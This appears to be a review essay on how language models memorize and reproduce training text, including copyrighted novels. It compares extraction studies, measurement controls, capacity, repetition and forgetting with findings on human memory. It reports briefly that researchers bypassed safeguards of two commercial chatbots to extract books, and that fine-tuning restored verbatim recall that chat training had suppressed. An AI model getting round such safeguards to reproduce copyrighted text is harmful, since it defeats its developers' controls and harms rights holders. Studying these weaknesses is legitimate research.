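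Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that Llama 3 70B models could also reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. The models reproduced other books only in pieces or hardly at all, and extraction rates were higher for more popular books. Cooper and colleagues describe their *Harry Potter* result as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

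### Commercial models

The companies behind commercial chatbots usually keep the weights private, so outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers gave four commercial models the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any other text from the book. They had to bypass the safeguards of two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

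Without access to probabilities, the researchers had to judge the output by comparing it with the real book. Their program looks for runs of matching words and joins neighboring runs if only a few words separate them. It then discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. The final score is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks, divided by the length of the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

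| Model | Share of the novel reproduced | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The highest of these scores is above Basinger's 88% on *Paradise Lost*, though the two measure different things. GPT-4.1's 4%, about 3,200 words, reflects where the model stopped more than how much it had memorized. Nearly all of the copying came from the first chapter, and the model then refused to continue. When the researchers started from the openings of later chapters, they could recover other memorized text. They also used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking.

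The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright and two older ones, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Its copy of *Gatsby* scored 97.5% despite repeating long stretches of the text, so a high score doesn't guarantee a clean copy.

When a model didn't copy a book, it often wrote its own version. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, yet it continued the opening scene with the right characters and roughly the right events. Where the novel has a figure with "flesh pale as milk", GPT-4.1 wrote "armor pale as bone". This looks more like a person retelling a story from its gist than any result in the table. However, the researchers examined only a few such passages informally, and the model could have taken some of the details from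 its prompt rather than from memory of the novel.

These tests took place in August and September 2025, and all four models are now old. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* provides some indirect evidence about later models. It reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions exactly or almost exactly. So newer models still memorize training text. But a fix to a computer program is far shorter than a novel, so this finding doesn't show how much of a book those models could reproduce.

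### When does a match show memorization?

A model can match a training text without having memorized it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of the phrase "two cups on the table". A model might produce it because it memorized the phrase from a particular novel, or because people often put cups on tables. Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences, which is the reason for the 50-token minimum.

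In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary prediction could be mistaken for memorization. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training ended. The later passages served as non-member controls, meaning comparable texts that the model can't have memorized. With targets of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. But the controls implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the implied false-positive rate was 0.04%. That 0.04% was based on a single control passage, which turned out not to be new to the model.

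The prompt can also supply the answer. A model that obeys "Repeat after me" will repeat a line from *Star Trek*, but it will repeat a sentence that someone wrote this morning just as well. A less obvious case is a published method that searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. The method counts a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized. Cooper and colleagues found that, on Llama 2 13B, it also counts a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after Meta trained the model.

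Both problems apply to the claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training led models to reproduce up to 85–90% of some books from plot summaries. Cooper disputes that figure because it counts matches as short as five words, and because a detailed summary can supply many of the words that later match. But he accepts the study's longest matches, which are hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction.

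The 2025 book study is more reliable because it included controls. The researchers tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. For one of these novels, the passage most likely to be reproduced, out of about 62,000, had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only widely quoted material from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

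Good controls are hard to find, partly because new books quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a 2025 novel from the same series, which shares its author and style, but they first had to remove the new novel's repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". For some texts, such as Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, no close match can exist because the author is dead.

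These results also answer the objection that a model might reproduce a book by luck. The model needs vastly fewer attempts to produce a passage from its training data than a similar passage that is new to it. That difference is the evidence of memorization, because even a program that samples tokens at random could produce almost anything given unlimited attempts.

### Memorized but out of reach

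The controls suggest that a threshold of 0.001 is far stricter than necessary. Cooper and colleagues set each book's threshold just above the probability of the most probable passage in a matching new book, which gave thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*.

Most of that text would be nearly impossible to get out of the model by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the novel would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with up to five edits allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the phrase "extractable memorization" for text that someone could realistically obtain.

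Kuhbandner tested whether people also retain more wording than they can produce. The evidence for Llama 3.1 70B is much stronger, because researchers can read its probabilities directly instead of inferring a weak memory from a few dozen choices.

### What the percentages leave out

Average rates can hide extreme cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but effectively all of *1984*. Companies facing copyright suits have used similarly low averages to describe memorization as a rare bug. An average is useful for estimating how much of a training set a model has memorized, but it is a poor guide to any one book. Likewise, the *Harry Potter* result is almost no help in estimating how much of an obscure novel a model has memorized.

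For a given book and model, a valid extraction figure is best read as a lower bound on what the model has memorized, because a different prompt may recover more. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes but nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Lengthening the prefix did not make passages from new books extractable, so the increase isn't just because longer prompts make any text predictable. Strict matching rules also miss some copying. The commercial study, for example, left out blocks under 100 words and could miss passages that a model reproduced in the wrong order.

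Other text in the prompt also affects whether a model reproduces a passage. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three models on 50,000 passages of web text, sometimes placing a related or unrelated document before the prefix. The added document suppressed memorized passages more often than it made passages extractable, but a test that used the prefix alone would have missed those that became extractable only with the document. Most of the changes involved passages close to the threshold for extractability, while strongly memorized ones remained extractable with or without the document. The study used 32-token targets and a very low threshold, about one chance in nine million, so many of these passages would rarely appear in ordinary use.

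A lower bound on how much of one book a model has memorized doesn't apply to books in general. The commercial study mostly used books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, and it mainly reported the most successful run for each model and book. Its results therefore show how much a model can reproduce in favorable conditions. To estimate how much of a typical book a model has memorized, researchers would need to choose books at random.

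## Why does a model keep one passage and lose another?

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of *1984* but less than 2% of most other books Cooper and colleagues tested. No model can store all of its training text, so the first question is how much its weights can hold.

### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so specifying a token takes 11 bits (2¹¹ is 2,048) and specifying a sequence takes 704. If training raises the model's probability for every correct token to one half, someone who has the model needs only 1 bit per token, or 64 in all, so the weights must hold the other 640. The researchers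 added up these savings over larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single number in the weights).

With ordinary text, a model can also predict a passage because it knows the language or the subject. To subtract this general knowledge, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, typically a larger one trained on more text:

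memorized bits = log₂(*p*ₘ / *p*ᵣ)

Here *p*ₘ and *p*ᵣ are the probabilities that the model and the reference model assign to the whole passage. A passage that is 1,024 times as probable under the model as under the reference model counts as 10 bits, and a passage that is more probable under the reference model counts as zero. A training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ might count as almost nothing, because a good reference model could work out the digits. The researchers call the memorized part "unintended memorization" and the rest generalization.

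A model can store the exact wording of only a small part of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. If storing the exact wording of ordinary prose takes 3 bits per token, the model's whole capacity would cover about 0.06% of the training text.

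That calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used for the estimate. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and went up to 1.5 billion only to test a related prediction about how well someone can tell whether a text was in the training data. Other methods give different figures. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, put the typical range at 2 to 4 bits, while Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got about 0.785 with small models trained on random labels. A lower figure would strengthen the conclusion, since it leaves even less room per token.

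Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text with all duplicates removed. As the datasets outgrew the models' capacity, the models stored less about each passage and learned more general patterns. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen. An average passage that appears once in a huge dataset is therefore unlikely to be extractable, so the passages that are extractable need a special explanation.

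### Repetition

Repetition is the obvious explanation, but its effect is hard to isolate in ordinary training data. The texts that recur most on the web, such as software licenses and prayers, are also formulaic, which might make them easy to memorize anyway. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Into this text they inserted book passages, Wikipedia extracts, invented biographies and other material, most of it 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times per item. They also removed matching documents from the web text to keep the counts accurate, and trained comparison models without any insertions.

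One of their tests, which resembles a recognition test, measures how often a model gives a higher probability to an inserted passage than to a similar passage that was not in its training data. Chance is 50%. The table gives the results for passages from little-read books, using models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
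| 8 billion parameters | 53.9% | 55.6% | 73.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1 billion parameters | 52.0% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, nothing inserted | 52.2% | 48.6% | 49.5% | 54.0% | 54.5% |

The last row shows how far the scores can differ from 50% without any memory, because some groups of passages are more predictable than others. By that standard, a single copy made no clear difference. The smaller model needed about four times as many copies as the larger one to reach 73%.

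A model needs more copies of a passage to reproduce its wording than to give it a higher probability. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but a difference in exact continuations appeared only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues also took pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other and inserted one from each pair into the training data. Models began to give the inserted version the higher probability at four copies. Because the two sentences mean the same thing, memory for the gist wouldn't help a model choose between them, so this tests memory for wording, like the test Kuhbandner gave to people.

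The effect of a given number of copies depends on how much other text the model is trained on. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized passages less well than models that saw the same number of copies among 100 billion. When the number of copies was equal, the smaller model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the larger one did only slightly better with the popular ones. So models probably memorize *Harry Potter* because so much of its text recurs in their training data, rather than because people write about it so often. The evidence for this is indirect, because the inserted passages were only 1,000 characters long and the models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B.

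People also need repetition to learn exact wording, but Harry Kay's experiment showed that hearing a text again is often not enough. Training a model is more like active practice, such as reciting a poem and checking each line against the page, because the program corrects the model's prediction at every token.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. When the test supplied the rest of the biography and asked for one missing fact, the larger model chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. But when the test supplied only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many copies. This fits Liu and Brainerd's finding that repeating a word strengthens people's verbatim memory, while adding related words strengthens their memory for gist.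 Paraphrasing didn't help in every case, though, as models trained on paraphrased exam questions did no better than chance on the original questions.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Not everything that a model reproduces exactly is heavily repeated. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages memorized by Pythia, a family of models with public training data. A passage counted if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The researchers sorted these passages into three groups:

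- Recitation covers text that appears at least six times in the training data, such as licenses, website boilerplate and prayers.
- Reconstruction covers templates that repeat a short sequence or count upward, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection covers everything else, which means text that appears five times or fewer and follows neither kind of template.

The names come from what the researchers call "colloquial" descriptions of human memory. Their account of reconstruction, in which people remember a general pattern and fill in the gaps, sounds like Bartlett's. But Bartlett's readers filled gaps with details that were plausible and often wrong, whereas a counting template has only one correct continuation. The test also accepts only exact matches, so every retelling that Bartlett collected would fail it. A model could continue the example above correctly even if that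 sequence had never been in its training data, just as a person can continue "2, 4, 6" without remembering a text. Most of this would count as generalization under the definitions of Morris and colleagues. The nearest human parallel is the way rhythm and rhyme limit the possible words in a half-remembered song, although the singer still has to remember something about that particular song.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the name "recollection", which suggests a person recalling something they met once. Many passages in this group are legal or religious texts, which exist in many similar versions. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model memorizes the slight differences between versions, such as two translations of one verse. If so, most of the content is common in the training data even though the exact wording is rare.

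Recitation accounts for most of the memorized passages at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.5% of memorized passages in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.3% in the largest (12 billion).

Prashanth and colleagues also report that copies beyond the fifth hardly affect whether a model memorizes a passage. That conflicts with the Hubble results, in which memory kept improving well beyond 16 copies. The Hubble experiment is better evidence on this point because its researchers assigned the number of copies at random. In natural data, a text with 200 copies may differ from a text with ten in many other ways.

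### Learning from one exposure

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, found that models tested immediately had learned a good deal from seeing a passage once, whereas the Hubble table seems to suggest that they learn almost nothing. The experiment followed a design Roger Shepard published in 1967, in which people studied a long list of sentences and then had to tell them from new ones. Orhan trained 19 models on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' original training data. A model was right if it then gave a studied sentence a higher probability than a new one.

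After a single exposure, nearly all the models scored very high and easily beat Shepard's volunteers. The models still did very well when the new sentence differed from the studied one by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Kuhbandner's students, choosing between synonyms after one reading, were right only about 60% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favors the models. Orhan searched for the training settings that gave the best memory, which nobody can do for a human reader, and Kuhbandner's students weren't expecting a memory test. But Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler than the ones the models had to learn, which should have helped the people.

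Two differences from Orhan's experiments probably explain why a single copy had so little effect in Hubble. Each weight update in Hubble was computed from about 2 million tokens, so one short passage contributed very little. Training also continued after the passage appeared, often for hundreds of billions of tokens, while Orhan's first tests came immediately after training on the sentences.

To test recall, Orhan gave the models the first half of each sentence and compared their continuations with the original. One exposure was far from enough for perfect recall, but after three, most models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly. People likewise find recognition easier than recall. Models had more trouble with random words than with sentences. After two exposures, the best models recalled sentences very well but were still near chance on random words. People similarly recall much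 less of a narrative when its parts are scrambled.

### Predictable and unusual text

Random words are an extreme case, and it is harder to say what makes one ordinary passage more memorable than another. Prashanth and colleagues found that models are more likely to memorize a passage with a predictable continuation and, except in templates, an unpredictable opening. They suggest that an unusual opening acts as a unique index because only one continuation follows it. A common opening such as "once upon a time" leads to many stories.

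The finding about predictable continuations is partly circular, because the researchers measured predictability with the trained model, and memorizing a passage makes it more predictable to that model. Orhan avoided this by measuring each sentence's probability before the model studied it. The sentences that one model recalled perfectly after a single exposure were no more predictable beforehand than the others, though they were shorter on average.

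The studies also seem to disagree about rare words. Morris and colleagues found that a small model trained mostly on English had best memorized the passages with the rarest words. Many of these passages were in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage when given its first token. But Prashanth and colleagues found that rare words make recollection less likely.

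The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count the bits a model has stored, and a passage of rare words contains more bits. Prashanth and colleagues count a passage only if the model gets every token right, and a rare word is a likely place for an error. A model could therefore store a lot of information about an unusual passage and still fail to reproduce it.

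Human memory shows a similar split. People tend to remember an item that stands out from the rest of a list, such as a number among words. But in prose, they often forget unfamiliar material first, as most of Bartlett's readers did with proper names. How well people and models remember unusual material depends on whether the test requires its exact form.

### Forgetting during training

Orhan also trained one model on the study sentences three times and then continued training it on news articles. Recall of the study sentences fell steeply over about the first ten updates and then much more slowly. After 100,000 updates, the model could still recall some of them almost perfectly. Memory for random words fell to chance after about ten updates. Recognition generally lasted much longer than recall.

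*FOREVER* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained on one task after another, which forgot about seven times as fast at first as it did later. Forgetting curves in people often have this shape too. Harry Bahrick, for example, found that people quickly lost some of the Spanish they had learned at school but kept the rest for decades.

The shared shape is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different processes can produce it. Suppose half of a set of memories each have a 50% chance of disappearing at each step, and the other half each have a 1% chance. On average, 49% are left after five steps and 45% after ten. The total falls fast and then slowly even though no individual memory becomes more durable. Orhan suggests that curves like this may arise in memory systems generally. *FOREVER* explicitly doesn't assume that models and brains work alike.

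The curve's horizontal axis also differs. Human forgetting is usually plotted against time and model forgetting against further training, because a model's weights don't change when it isn't being trained.

If later training erodes memories, a model should retain passages better when they appear late in training. Wei and colleagues tested this with six 1-billion-parameter models, inserting all the copies of the passages during one half or one quarter of training. The model given the copies only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, and even passages with 256 copies faded once the insertions stopped. The model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on copies spread throughout.

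Prashanth and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a passage's position in Pythia's training made no difference to whether it was memorized. This may be compatible with the Hubble result. Copies of a naturally repeated text are usually scattered throughout training, so a passage that appears early is likely to appear again later. The Hubble researchers deliberately removed those later copies.

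Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined what the reminders do. At various points in Pythia's training, they simulated one weight update and calculated how much of the change in a passage's probability came from a copy of that passage and how much came from other text.

Copies of a heavily repeated passage pushed the model's weights strongly toward its exact wording, but the other training text pushed them away again. The model kept such a passage only because new copies kept restoring it. The other text had almost no effect, on average, on the rare passages that the model kept, so the model could keep them without repetition.

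However, rare passages that the model had not memorized faced equally little opposition, but an update from one of these passages was less well aimed at reproducing its wording. The study doesn't fully explain why some passages produce better-aimed updates. It also used only 32 passages per group, and the updates were simulated.

Eichin and colleagues found that much of the learning happens early. Before a tenth of training was over, Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually memorize. This is consistent with the Hubble result, because a passage learned early can still need later copies to stay memorized.

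Psychologists call it interference when new learning disrupts old memories, though in people the term refers mainly to competition between similar memories. Eichin and colleagues measured the effect of training text in general and did not test whether similar text did more damage.

### Model size and spare capacity

A model with unused capacity forgets less when it learns something new. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then taught them Spanish, adding a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. A model that had seen only 20 tokens of English per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full and had to lose some English to learn Spanish. In other experiments, mixing in old training text almost eliminated forgetting, and text the model had generated worked about as well.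 These experiments measured general performance, so they don't show whether the models kept particular passages.

Spare capacity also affects how fast a model memorizes. The small models studied by Song and Ye took longer to memorize random data when the data would fill a larger share of their capacity. By the fitted formula, data filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and data filling four tenths takes about 1,000. A larger model has more room to learn a passage and, as Eichin and colleagues found, also loses less of it to other text. Comparing larger and smaller models in this way has no good human equivalent.

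### Spacing

People usually remember material longer if they spread out their study sessions instead of cramming, and flashcard programs such as SuperMemo schedule reviews to use this effect. *When to Review* (2026) applies SuperMemo's schedule to a model that is learning new material, replaying old training examples according to how well the model still predicts them. This recovered old knowledge that ordinary training lost, without slowing the learning of new facts. For the larger of the two model sizes, it also preserved general abilities better than replaying old examples evenly. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) similarly argues that repeating a text too soon is wasteful, because the model hasn't yet forgotten it.

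Neither result isolates the effect of spacing. The SuperMemo schedule also chooses which examples to repeat, so the benefit could come from concentrating on the weakest ones. In the Hubble results, memory was weaker when the same copies were spread through five times as much text, which also added far more competing text, and stronger when they were packed into the last quarter of training, which also left less time to forget. These differences could explain why the results seem to show the opposite of a spacing effect. To test whether models have a human-like spacing effect, researchers would have to vary only the gaps between copies, keeping the training text, the number of copies and the position of the last copy the same.

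## How do cues and paraphrase shape what a model recalls?

What people can remember depends a good deal on the cues they get. In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson argued that a cue works when it matches what the person stored while learning. Rubin's students tended to start and stop at natural pauses when recalling a memorized text, and they got further when he supplied a first letter or a small word. A language model also needs a cue, and researchers can vary it precisely by taking it from the opening or middle of a text, or by describing the text in other words.

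### Openings, middles and displaced text

People who know a song by heart often can't start at the third verse without running through the first two. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 in *Beyond Memorization* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on 440 Wikipedia passages until it could recite most of them exactly from their titles. When asked for a sentence by its number, the model was right only 34.5% of the time, mostly on first sentences. Having it recite the whole passage before answering raised this to 98.5%. The later sentences were stored in its weights, but the model had to recite from the beginning to reach them.

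The cue in that test included a title and a sentence number but none of the passage's words. Words from the middle can be effective cues, as Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* showed.

But even exact text from the middle of a passage can fail as a cue if every copy in training began at the same point. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on 83 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. Each excerpt exactly filled the model's input, so every copy began at the same place. Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model (8 billion parameters) reproduced the next 8,000 without error for 248 of the excerpts repeated 128 times. Recall fell sharply when the cue began only 64 or 128 tokens later, and longer cues recovered only part of the loss.

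The researchers then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text, so that the repeated part always came late in the input. Even prompts with 500 tokens of the repeated part then recovered almost none of the original text. After 128 copies, the largest model's output scored 0.181 for overlap with the original, about the same as two unrelated texts, compared with 0.965 for excerpts left in place.

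The model still retained traces of the displaced text. When the researchers fed it the correct words and measured its predictions, its uncertainty at each position was equivalent to choosing among fewer than four equally likely tokens, compared with about 82 for text it had seen once.

For random strings, *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports a different pattern. Models could recall the target from a short stretch of text just before it, and the target's position in the string hardly mattered, except in some older models. The book experiment was very different because training also included tens of billions of tokens of other text, which gave the model many other possible continuations for any given sentence. Copies of a popular novel on the web are also split and quoted at many different points, which probably explains why Llama 3.1 70B could continue *Harry Potter* from almost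 anywhere in the book.

Longer cues make recall steadier. When Satvaty and colleagues placed another document before the cue, the set of extractable passages changed less with 128-token cues than with 32-token ones. Text before a gap also helps recall more than text after it, even in models trained to fill gaps. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), wrong text before the gap reduced recall much more than wrong text after it.

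Changing a single token in a cue can disrupt a model's recall of a memorized passage. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) tested this by changing one token at a time in 50-token cues. Tokens near the end of the cue usually mattered most, but some passages depended on a few distinctive tokens much earlier. Changing one of these could alter as many as 45 of the next 50 tokens, and the new text could pass for a paraphrase of the original.

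That resembles how a reader remembers the gist of a text after forgetting its wording, but it could just as well be ordinary prediction from the other 49 tokens.

### Cues that give the meaning

A cue can trigger recall without exactly matching the training text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a Pythia model could still produce a memorized continuation after researchers replaced words in the cue with synonyms, or names with other names of the same kind. It did so more often than after random replacements, but not reliably.

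Persian poetry allows a more direct test of meaning as a cue, since Iranians often quote a verse and expect the listener to supply the next. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models from 2025 the first verse of a couplet by the classical poet Hafez and asked for the second, sometimes with extra help. The table shows how often three of the models produced the second verse, allowing for small errors.

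| Help given besides the poet's name and first verse | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Prose explanation of the couplet | 51.6% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| The same explanation, reworded | 44.5% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Two key words from the missing verse | 33.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| All the words of the missing verse, shuffled | 23.1% | 13.0% | 11.9% |

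The original explanation helped GPT-5.2, but a rewording that kept the meaning and few of the words helped no more than the first verse alone. The benefit therefore probably came largely from shared words. More surprisingly, GPT-5.2 did worse when given two of the missing words, and worse still when given all of them in shuffled order. Either cue would normally help a person who half remembers a line. Perhaps the extra words made the task more like solving a puzzle than continuing a poem. This wasn't a general weakness, since GPT-5.2 completed 98% of the tested lines from Shakespeare's sonnets with the shuffled words, compared with 92.6% without help.

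Models were much better at recognizing a verse than at producing it. Google's Gemma 3 27B completed 0.2% of the Hafez couplets, but it picked the right verse from three options 51.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. For another poet, Saadi, GPT-5.2 completed 2.6% and recognized 85.5%. Models may have made some of these choices by judging how well a verse fit the one before it. Adding the prose explanation raised most models' recognition above 90%, but this is weak evidence of memory, because a model can match a verse to the explanation without remembering it.

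### Plot summaries as cues

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* makes a much stronger claim for cues based on meaning. The researchers fine-tuned three models, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to write a passage in an author's style from a summary of its plot. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of this training. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by other authors, with unbroken verbatim runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had followed the plots in its own words, with no verbatim run longer than 26 words.

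The percentages combine 100 attempts at each passage and count every match of at least five words, after removing phrases that also appear in the summary. Cooper's objection to such short matches is partly justified. In the tests on other authors, about 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The fine-tuned models' output scored about 11% on average even when the researchers compared it with unrelated books. But chance can't explain the best results. With GPT-4o, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

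The fine-tuning didn't include the test books, so the models can't have learned their wording from it. The researchers also varied the training text, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are old and widely available online, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories had little effect. The researchers infer that fine-tuning on text from a model's original training restores access to what the model memorized then. However, the machine-written stories may also have taught the models a plainer style, which could explain some of the difference.

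Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, since Meta released both the base model and the chat version. On the same measure, the base model scored 92%, while the chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The text evidently remained in the weights after chat training, which had mostly kept the model from reproducing it. Although the fine-tuning used only English, it also restored the model's recall of much of two French novels.

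The summaries were much more detailed than the blurb on a book's cover. They were about half as long as the passages, kept the characters' names and followed the original order of events. On average, they contained about a fifth of a passage's distinctive vocabulary. But summaries that shared more words with a passage didn't elicit noticeably longer runs of text, as all the correlations were close to zero.

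A summary might also work without the model recalling a whole passage at once. If one of the 100 attempts happens to begin with a few words of a memorized sentence, those words become an ordinary verbatim cue for the rest.

### Does the model organize its memories by association?

The fine-tuned models often responded to a summary with a passage from the wrong part of the book. Among matching runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from the wrong part for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. One passage from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. The misplaced passages also tended to resemble the summary in meaning. They were among the 10% of the book's passages most similar to it 4.4 times as often as expected by chance. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* concludes from this that models store memorized text as a web of associations, in which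 an author's name or a plot description leads to the wording.

The results support part of this. A cue related in meaning to a passage is more likely than an unrelated one to make the model recall it, as the synonym experiment with Pythia also showed. But the association is loose. If chance is 10%, 4.4 times chance is 44%, so more than half of the misplaced passages weren't especially similar to the summary. The passage with 23 summaries may be so strongly memorized that many loosely related cues trigger it. Scenes with the same characters also share names, which could produce the pattern without any link between themes. Researchers could test this by changing the names in the summaries and keeping the plot the same.

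Even a perfect match between cues and meaning wouldn't show how the weights store the text. A subject catalog lets readers find a library's books by topic even if the library shelves them in the order it bought them.

### Learning facts without their wording

A model can also learn what a text states without being able to reproduce it. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on these documents mixed with 19 times as much ordinary web text. After fewer than five passes through the documents, the models had improved at multiple-choice questions about the events, but even the strongest models were still far from being able to complete all the documents word for word.

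The models learned least from structured fact sheets, which listed the people, places and events in each story. They soon memorized the sheets almost perfectly, but this hardly helped them answer questions. This may be partly because there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet more often and saw less variety.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had reported a similar result in 2023, using small models and invented biographies. When each biography appeared in only one version, a model could recite it but mostly couldn't answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. It could answer them when the same facts appeared in several wordings and orders. The Hubble models trained on paraphrased biographies also did better when the only cue was a name. This is probably because a single version ties each fact to the exact words before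 it, whereas in varied versions the name is the only cue that always appears.

People seem to need fewer paraphrases than models do to retain what a text means. Bartlett's readers kept the outline of a strange story after reading only one version of it. In these experiments, a model trained on only one wording could memorize the words but gain little usable knowledge of what they meant.

### How to tell remembered gist from inference

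Remembering the gist of a text is hard to prove because a capable model can often guess it. If a model correctly states that a detective novel ends with an arrest, it may be remembering that novel or drawing on what it has learned about detective novels in general.

Using invented events removes much of this problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the documents, and kept a third of the events out of training. Training still raised scores on questions about those unseen events, almost as much as on questions about the events used in training. The models had evidently learned something about what such stories tend to contain, and the researchers concede that they can't fully separate this from memory for particular facts.

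The fairest measure of memory is therefore how much more the model improves on questions about studied events than on questions about unseen ones. If training raises its score from 40% to 60% on the studied events and from 40% to 55% on the unseen ones, only 5 of the 20 points gained can safely count as remembered facts. Researchers can sharpen the test by asking about arbitrary details, such as a street number, that no one could work out from the rest of the story.

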